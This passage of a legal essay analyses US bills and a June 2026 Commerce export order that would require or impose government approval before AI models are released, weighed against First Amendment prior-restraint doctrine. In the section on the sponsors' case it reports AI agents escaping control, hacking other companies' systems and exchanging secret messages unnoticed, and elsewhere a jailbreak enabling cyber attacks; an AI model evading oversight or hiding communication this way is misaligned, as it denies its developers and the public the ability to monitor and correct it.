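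The FDA analogy holds partly for specialised AI models, such as one that recommends treatments to doctors. The government can require evidence for such a model and restrict misleading advertisements for it. Requiring approval of the advice itself is legally riskier, especially after *Chiles*, in which the Supreme Court protected what a licensed counsellor told her clients. No appeals court seems to have decided whether the FDA's review of advice-giving software is a prior restraint. The agency's long practice therefore shows that the system works administratively, but it is weak evidence that the system is constitutional.

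The comparison with the FDA mostly fails for a general-purpose chatbot. The FDA's best victory concerned advertising on a label, and even there the agency needed a deadline and a definite standard to win. It lost *Pearson* and *Western States* because it had not tried milder measures first. Judges would be unlikely to ask less of a licensing office that restricted fully protected speech.

Publishing the weights of a general-purpose model is the hardest case. The practical reason for requiring approval in advance is strongest there, but the developer also looks most like a publisher and has no stated use for the licensing office to approve. None of the FDA's speech cases involved accurate information that a reader could use to kill strangers, so they don't settle whether the office could refuse to license a model for that reason.

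## Bills that would require federal approval before release

No federal law requires approval before a company releases an AI model, although members of Congress have proposed such laws since 2023. Their bills differ in who would have to apply, when an official could refuse approval, and how a company could challenge a refusal. One bill would require federal testing before release but would not let the testers block a model that did badly.

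### Altman's agency and the 2023 framework

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, suggested a safety review like the FDA's. When a senator asked how the law should determine which models needed a licence, Altman said that a limit on computing power would be easiest to apply, but that he preferred a test of what a model could do. His examples of abilities that could trigger the requirement included helping to create new biological agents and influencing people's beliefs.

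A licensing requirement justified by a model's ability to persuade would be almost impossible to defend, because much protected speech is meant to change people's beliefs. The risk that a model could help someone make biological weapons is a far better justification.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican, published a one-page framework that September. They wanted an independent body to license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses like facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The framework did not include a standard for refusing a licence, a deadline or an appeal.

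Altman later turned against the idea. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

### The Romney–Reed veto

In December 2024 Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and three others introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have let a federal official forbid a model's release. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. Its text is far more detailed than the 2023 framework.

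The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a new under secretary. It covered models that people in the United States could use and whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A covered model also had to be either general-purpose or "designed to produce outputs relating to" biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The developer would run a test designed by the office and submit the results. The under secretary could review them and prohibit the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

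The developer had to test the model and notify the office but did not quite need a licence, because release became unlawful only if the under secretary prohibited it. If the office did nothing, the company could go ahead, much as a drug company could under the 1938 law unless the FDA objected. The commerce secretary could have written rules on timing, which might have added a waiting period.

The office could refuse approval on much narrower grounds than the "unreasonable risk" standard in the hypothetical licence. It could require tests only for the five listed risks, so it had no obvious way to punish a developer for a model's political answers. It also had to write standard rubrics for judging the test results and send those rubrics to Congress.

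To decide whether a model added danger, the office would compare it with a baseline, which the bill defined as what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model. This definition has a serious flaw, because it would let the office refuse a release that added nothing to what attackers already had. Suppose one company releases a model that can plan a cyber attack, and a year later a rival applies to release another that is no better at it. The office would compare the second model with a world that had no frontier models. In the hydrogen bomb case, by contrast, Judge Warren asked what was already public. Congress could fix the definition by including models already on the market in the baseline.

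### Testing without a veto

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill with tougher penalties but weaker powers than their earlier framework. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would have the Energy Department test every system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to join the testing programme and hand over whatever the department requested, including source code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million per day of violation.

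The bill's testers would collect data on how likely a system is to escape human control, deceive its operators, help an enemy build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also collect data on harm to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. The developer would get a report, and Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

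Officials could not block a release because of the test results. The bill therefore imposes a duty to submit to tests, which would get more lenient treatment than a licence under Justice White's reasoning in *Lowe*. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless called it a "de facto regulatory scheme", because of its demands for information and the penalty that enforces them, and expected it to grow into active regulation.

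The commentator has a point, because the bill does not define participation. If a developer participates by handing over its files, it can release the model the next day. If it must also wait for the testers to finish, it cannot release the model until they do, and the bill sets them no deadline. The department could also keep asking for more material, and a company that released its model while late with an answer would be breaking the law. A court would probably choose the narrower reading to avoid a constitutional problem, but few companies would risk penalties of $1 million a day to find out.

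The rule would most burden people who share models freely, because a "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a covered system, and publishing weights counts as release. A university group that retrained a very large open model and posted the result would have the same duties as OpenAI.

In 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, backed a third approach, an AI Safety Board that would have access to new models for 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill's passage in September. Warner promised to try again (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

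On those terms, the board could examine a model but not block its release. A power to refuse would have to come from a separate clause. Without one, the company could release the model after 45 days regardless of what the board found. The Second Circuit upheld a much longer wait, 540 days for supplement claims, but that case involved commercial speech. A judge who gave a model's answers full First Amendment protection would want to know what the government does with the time. Warning hospitals and power companies about a new hacking ability is a good use of 45 days. If the board only writes a report, a court could reasonably ask why it cannot do so after release.

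### A pause, then a licence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further than the other bills. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause work on other advanced systems and then allow them only with federal approval. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 10538 the next day.

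The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the bill's announcement by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defined it as systems that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might have included some models already on sale. The release that accompanied the bill, available in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, changed this to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also covered AI capable of disempowering humanity.

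For other systems, the House bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. That is a tenth of the figure in the Senate bills of 2024 and 2025, and it matches the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the House bill's threshold every year.

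During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not already available. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model and approval before releasing it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a company to disconnect, alter or disable a dangerous system. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit intellectual property.

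Two features of the pause would trouble a judge. Its end depends on the executive branch, so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. In the Dallas case, the Supreme Court objected to a licence that building inspectors could delay indefinitely, and this pause would delay a whole industry. The ban on modifying models also seems to cover repairs, so a company that found a flaw in its safeguards might have to leave it unfixed or withdraw the service.

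### How the procedures compare

The table lists the three bills that would restrict release most directly. It omits the Safety Board bill because that bill would grant a right of access but no power to refuse release.

| | Romney–Reed (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | Sanders–Casar (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | More than 10²⁶ training operations, plus a general purpose or a design for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber outputs | More than 10²⁶ training operations | At least 10²⁵ training operations |
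| Who decides | An under secretary of commerce | The Energy Department tests, but nobody approves | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Ground for refusal | Insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk | None, though release without taking part is unlawful | Rules the department would write |
| Deadline | 90 days | None | None in the sponsors' summary |
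| Appeal | A second review, or the commerce secretary, 90 days each | None | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Penalty | Up to 10 years in prison, and fines of up to $1 million a day | Fines of at least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison, a 10-year ban from the industry, loss of authorisation, forfeiture |

The Romney–Reed bill comes closest to meeting the safeguards in *Freedman*, though it would still fail a strict application of them. The office would never have to prove its case to a judge. A company that appealed to the secretary could wait 90 days for the review, 5 for the result and 90 for the appeal, a total of 185 days. Requesting a second review before the appeal would raise the total to 280. The company could also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, but that law sets no deadline for judges, who usually defer to agencies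 on technical questions. The 90-day review would not begin until the under secretary accepted the company's notice, so an office that wanted more time could find the paperwork incomplete.

If a court treated the law as content-neutral, as in *Thomas*, most of it would be acceptable because the grounds for decision are definite and the office has a deadline.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill needs no standard for refusal as long as nobody has the power to refuse, but it does need to state that a developer may release its model once it has delivered the required material or a fixed number of days has passed. Of the three bills, only the Sanders–Casar bill would create a true licence, so the missing safeguards matter most there. If its full text contains no more procedural safeguards than the summary, a court that treated a model's answers as speech would strike down the approval requirement without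 deciding how dangerous the models are.

### Counting computation or reading answers

All of these bills except Warner's start with a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Supporters can argue that such a threshold is content-neutral, since a model can pass 10²⁶ operations whether its developers trained it on poetry or chemistry. Chicago similarly required a permit for any gathering of more than fifty people, regardless of their message.

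A neutral threshold determines only who has to apply for a licence. Maryland's film board reviewed every film, but it was still a censor because it refused films for what they showed. The constitutional character of a licence therefore depends mostly on the grounds for refusing it, and a neutral threshold does not make a content-based refusal constitutional.

The Romney–Reed bill's threshold is mainly a number, but its ground for refusing approval is whether the developer had done enough to stop the model "producing outputs" that pose one of the five risks. An official applying that standard reads answers about toxins and reactors and ignores answers about tax law. Under *Reed*, singling out a topic in this way makes the rule content-based. The way to pass the review is also to train the model to refuse certain questions, which changes what it says.

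*Holder* also supports this side of the argument, although the government won. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the claim that the terrorism law regulated only conduct. Whether the plaintiffs could speak to the banned groups depended on what they said, because the law barred teaching a "specific skill" but allowed sharing general knowledge. A test of whether a model can teach someone to culture a pathogen separates specific skills from general knowledge in much the same way.

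The government's best reply is that the office would judge a model against a baseline, by how much more a person could do with it than without it. Subject matter alone would not determine that. A model that repeated what any chemistry textbook contains would pass, while one that discussed the same chemistry in the same tone but supplied a missing step would fail. Supporters can add that *City of Austin* allows officials to read the model's answers to find this out.

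This reply is incomplete because the extra danger exists only if a reader understands the answer. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a case about a ban on hostile signs near embassies, Justice O'Connor reasoned that a rule aimed at how speech affects its audience does not count as a rule about the speech's secondary effects. An explanation is still speech even if its effect can be measured precisely.

When a model carries out cyber attacks itself, *Vartuli* and *Corley* support the government because testing examines what the model does. A tester can put the model on a practice network and record whether it gets into the protected machines.

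The better view is that a capability test is content-neutral when it measures what a model does by itself and content-based when it measures what the model teaches. A bill that combines both in one standard, as Romney and Reed did, puts the stronger, content-neutral half at risk, because a developer refused permission over cyber attacks could attack the whole standard as content-based for also covering explanations. Congress would do better to write two provisions that can stand separately. One would cover autonomous attacks, with the ordinary protections of *Thomas*. The other would cover weapons knowledge and require the office to go to court and prove its case.

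Congress could instead avoid reading models' answers by banning every model above a certain size, as the Sanders–Casar pause would. This is the most neutral rule available, but a developer would attack it as too broad. It would be hard to defend even under intermediate scrutiny, because it would stop a translation model as well as a bomb-making model. A narrower rule would burden less speech, but it would be less neutral because regulators would have to look at what a model can do, which for a chatbot means looking at what it says.

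One clear advantage of a computing threshold is that a company knows whether it has to apply, but that advantage shrinks if an official can change the number. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The Sanders–Casar bill leaves the annual adjustment to the department's own secretary, who could lower the number to catch a company the administration disliked. *Lakewood* suggests that judges would take that risk into account.

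### The sponsors' case and the critics'

The best argument for the Sanders–Casar bill is the companies' own record. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all recently admitted that their AI had got out of their control and hacked into other companies' systems. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors add that all three had promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind.

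Such a promise is hard for one company to keep alone, because pausing gives its rivals time, whereas a law would stop every company at once. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thought an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

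The July incident also supports the bill's most unusual feature, its control over development. OpenAI was running the agents itself when they escaped, so a licence that covered only release would not have stopped them. Control over development also partly answers Helen Toner's objection that approval before release ignores internal use. It may be easier to defend constitutionally too, because a model that nobody outside the company can use has no readers to protect. FIRE would reply that the right to publish something includes the right to make it.

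The incident is weaker evidence for stopping a particular release. Some agents broke into systems, and if testers found that kind of measured, repeatable danger in the model under review, it could satisfy something close to Stewart's test. But the incident does not establish that every model above 10²⁵ operations is dangerous. The pause would require no finding about any model, and Brennan would have called that surmise. Even the Romney–Reed office would have had to find only that the developer had left a risk "insufficiently mitigated", not that harm was likely or imminent.

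Critics mainly object to the power the Sanders–Casar bill would give one department, which would decide which companies may build advanced AI and could withdraw a company's authorisation. The sponsors call withdrawal a "corporate death penalty". The worry about political pressure in *Lakewood*, which Castro shares, applies more strongly here, because a company facing such penalties would have a strong incentive to please officials. The sponsors propose an advisory board of independent scientists, but its advice would not bind the secretary.

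Critics also warn that slowing AI development in the United States would cause it to lose ground to China. The sponsors would address this with export controls and international agreements, but the U.S. pause would begin without waiting for other countries to agree. The Standard reports that the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409, although the order includes some measures against national security risks.

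The critics are more persuasive about the breadth of the pause and the department's discretion than about the approval requirement itself. A law that required evidence about a particular model and sent disputes quickly to a judge would answer many of their objections about power. It would not address foreign competition, since models trained abroad would keep improving in the meantime.

### After the 2026 election

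Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

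All pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their allies will include Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day. Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, has a plan to ban superintelligence and create an independent safety agency.

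A licensing law is still unlikely before 2029. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats are 11 short of that in the Senate and about 30 short in the House.

Bills that require testing have better prospects than bills that require licences. Hawley's bill would have at least his own Republican vote. Cruz's objection stopped the Safety Board bill only because its supporters were trying to pass it without a full debate. A Democratic majority can give it an ordinary vote. Sponsors might also attach a testing rule to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. In November, lawmakers in both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to that bill.

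Democrats also disagree on what they want. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington has published a framework built around prompt reporting of safety incidents. She is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which received both the Sanders and the Hawley–Blumenthal bills. In the House, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which would allow emergency orders against a model but require no licence, and she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take over part of their work.

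Passing AI legislation can be slow. In the outgoing Congress, eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, combined with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That combination might attract Republicans who dislike state regulation, but many Democrats want to keep the state laws.

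Committee chairs can investigate without the president's signature. Democrats have promised hearings and subpoenas, and they and outside groups want AI companies to disclose more about safety incidents. Evidence from these investigations could matter in court years later, because a judge reviewing a licensing law would ask what Congress knew about the danger when it passed the law. Several possible presidential candidates published AI plans in September 2026, and a licensing bill would have a much better chance of becoming law under a president who supported it.

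## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Congress has never required a licence for an AI model. For 18 days in June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

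### The executive order of 2 June

The White House was controlling access to Anthropic's models before it issued any order. After announcing Claude Mythos in April, Anthropic shared it with selected companies under its Project Glasswing programme. When Anthropic wanted to add more companies, the White House refused. Anthropic complied, although it was not clear that any law required it to, as the blogger TheZvi recounted in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. He thought a well-designed approval system might be necessary but expected an improvised one.

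On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide, using a classified benchmark, which models are good enough at cyber attacks to count as "covered frontier models". It also gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The order does not limit the time between the release to partners and the public release.

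The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks secured the disclaimer because he feared that licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator.

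The disclaimer is weaker than it looks because it applies only to its own section, and the order elsewhere preserves every power that departments already have by law. Another clause denies companies any right they could enforce in court. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes a "stark contradiction" between the order and what Commerce did ten days later. The two did conflict as policy, but Commerce did not break the order's terms by using a different law.

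### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block cyber work, among other things. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards removed and went to far fewer customers.

Another company then told the administration that it had found a jailbreak. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, an official told Axios, and when that failed they turned to export controls.

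Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. By midnight it had switched off both models worldwide, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

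Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 could go to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and that Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Anthropic had earlier released a model without permission, but according to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it had now committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models.

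On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that public access to Fable 5 returned the same day.

### What law Commerce relied on

Press accounts disagreed about the grounds for the order. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Citing Reuters, iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that he had warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries. Lawyers who had not yet seen the letter guessed that the order relied on a power over weapons of mass destruction, as in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to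 the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Lutnick named this risk in the regulation's own words but gave no facts to show that it existed.

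Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, sends it privately to one company, and the licence requirement applies at once without a public rule. BIS had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries, and his order covered every foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that.

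The facts are still in dispute. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon workable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any jailbreak.

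In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, and that no other department had reviewed the order, because none had to. Commerce has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

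### FIRE's claim

The free-speech group FIRE objected to the controls in *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in The Eternally Radical Idea, a newsletter that reports on FIRE's work. FIRE argued that the controls served as "a prior restraint or a licensing system" because Anthropic had to obtain approval before it could operate what FIRE considers expressive systems. It also compared the shutdown to the internet "kill switch" that repressive governments use. FIRE complained that the public did not know which legal authority the government had invoked, but Bloomberg had already revealed this by publishing the letter on 16 June.

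FIRE is right about the form of the order. The licence requirement makes it look like a permit scheme, but Lutnick imposed it on two named models, much as the Minnesota judge had barred one named newspaper. Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days when he issued the order, but the majority in *Near* rejected a similar defence. It is still unclear whether Anthropic was offering speech, a question that the judge in Garcia's case left undecided.

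The government can also argue that the order covered only foreigners. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. On this view, Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality. But the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the country, such as students and engineers on work visas, whom the First Amendment does protect. Lutnick's letter took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check, even if one was possible. Hughes tested the Minnesota law by its practical effect, and the practical effect of this order was to take the model away from every American who used it.

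### The government's reply

The government's best reply to FIRE is that it was controlling access to a dangerous capability and had no interest in any message. Courts have accepted similar arguments about technical information. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld an engineer's conviction for trying to send naval technical data to China and rejected his First Amendment defence. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), describes the government's reasoning as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

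The letter of 26 June supports this reply. It allowed organisations that defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the filtered version stayed off the market. That decision fits a concern about who would use the model better than an attempt to suppress its output.

Much of the legal analysis depends on what Commerce controlled. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers whether it controlled the weights, the dangerous answers, or access to the running model. A control on the weights fits export law best and restricts speech least, but because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, such a control would have affected only the company's foreign employees.

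A control on a model's answers would reach users. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain equipment and software, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes a model's output if it would enable a cyber attack. This theory avoids a difficulty in the export rules, because a user plainly receives the answer. But it would also be the weakest theory under the First Amendment, because the need for a licence would depend on what the text explains.

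Lutnick chose to control access. This option looks the most content-neutral, because nobody has to read the models' answers to apply it, but it has the weakest basis in the statute. Commerce had told companies in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law did not yet cover it.

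The essay on the Harvard Law Review blog predicts that Commerce will respond that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because foreign laboratories can ask it a vast number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This reason doesn't depend on what the answers say, and it resembles the concern about Chinese data collection that led the Supreme Court to uphold the TikTok law. But the public accounts of June 2026 concern a jailbreak, not distillation, and a court would look at the government's actual reason.

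A judge who found the order content-neutral would still ask whether it burdened much more speech than necessary. The order blocked every use of both models, from translation to tax questions, although the danger concerned computer code. It covered Canada and Britain as well as China. The list of trusted partners suggests that a narrower order was possible from the beginning. The government would answer that it had to act within days and could not draw up such a list overnight. That argument is reasonable for the first week but weaker by the third.

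Export law would also do little to stop the publication of model weights, the kind of release that is hardest to reverse. The exemption for widely shared software generally covers open-source programs, according to the legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. A company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can still correct mistakes, therefore faces stricter control. Commerce could try to stop a developer before it publishes the weights, when the exemption does not clearly apply, but that would mean forbidding a publication.

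### Standards, deadline, reasons and a judge

If releasing a model is speech, the order must meet the requirements courts have set for permit schemes, but it meets very few of them.

- **Standards.** Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". That is slightly unfair, because the regulation does state a ground, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. But Commerce applied it to every foreigner, so the ground no longer limited anything. It reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the criteria and whether he had tested all models against the same ones, in Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).
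- **Deadline.** "Until further notice" is not a deadline. Under the general export rules, officials should resolve an ordinary licence application or send it to the president within 90 days, though several things can stop the clock. In 1971 the *New York Times* was under a court order for 15 days, during which its case went all the way to the Supreme Court. The restriction on Anthropic lasted 18, and it ended through negotiation.
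- **Reasons.** Lutnick named a legal category of risk without evidence. The members of Congress asked when officials had first raised their concern, and whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem.
- **A route to court.** The government did not have to go to a judge or prove anything. Anthropic would have had to sue, with its models offline in the meantime. The 2018 Act also excludes decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

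The same members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's procedure for emerging technology, which calls for review by several agencies and public notice. If it had not, a court could strike down such an order without ruling on the First Amendment, and judges usually prefer to decide a case on the narrower ground.

The strongest objection is that the government sometimes needs secrecy and speed. A public notice describing a working jailbreak would help attackers find it. But the government could have shown its evidence to Anthropic in writing, or to a judge in private, as it did in the hydrogen bomb case.

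### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented towards Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI then released the model widely.

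No law required OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and no official is known to have threatened the company, but the Center calls the result de facto licensing. Whether it was legally a restraint depends on how courts treat official pressure, a question that two Supreme Court decisions mostly answer.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a commission that Rhode Island had created to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it found "objectionable", thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer visited him to ask what he had done. The distributor withdrew the books. The commission argued that it only gave advice and could not ban anything. Justice Brennan looked at how the system worked in practice, found that it was informal censorship,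 and held it unconstitutional because it had none of the protections that a lawful prior restraint would need. The publishers could sue even though they had never received the notices.

The other case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association. A unanimous Court held that the NRA had a valid claim if this was true. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not use the threat of their legal powers to punish or suppress speech. Judges distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

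These factors point in different directions for GPT-5.6. The request seems to have been worded politely. Commerce had shown its power two weeks earlier, when it took a rival's models off the market after that rival declined a similar request. Altman did not welcome the delay, though OpenAI described the limited release as a "short-term step" and the best way to reach more users soon. There was no direct threat to OpenAI.

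At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that any company ignoring the path in the June executive order now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models, according to S&P Global. A developer that felt forced into the framework after that hearing would have much better evidence of coercion than OpenAI had in June.

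The government could still win. Brennan accepted in *Bantam Books* that officials may informally consult a distributor to help him obey a valid law. If export law covers hosted models, Kessler was only telling companies what the law allows. Otherwise, he was warning them about a power the department lacks, which looks much more like coercion.

The government's purpose also matters. The Rhode Island commission disliked the books, and Vullo allegedly disliked the NRA's politics. Nothing known about the GPT-5.6 request suggests that officials cared what the model says about politics. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, citing an earlier Trump order against "woke AI", but it offers no evidence that they have done so. The worry is reasonable mainly because a private negotiation would leave no record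 to check.

Users suing over the delay of GPT-5.6 would also have to show that the government caused it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing to sue the government over the removal of their posts because they could not show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused it. OpenAI's statement that it acted at the government's request would make this easier to prove, but users would still have to show that they were likely to face a similar delay again.

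### The customer that sued

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the directive cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). The start-up has employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5.

The claims reported so far are mainly statutory. Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". To protect the free flow of information, Congress exempted such materials from the president's emergency economic powers. Legion is thus using a statute to make a First Amendment argument, but the argument is incomplete because the exemption is in the emergency powers law and Lutnick cited a different law.

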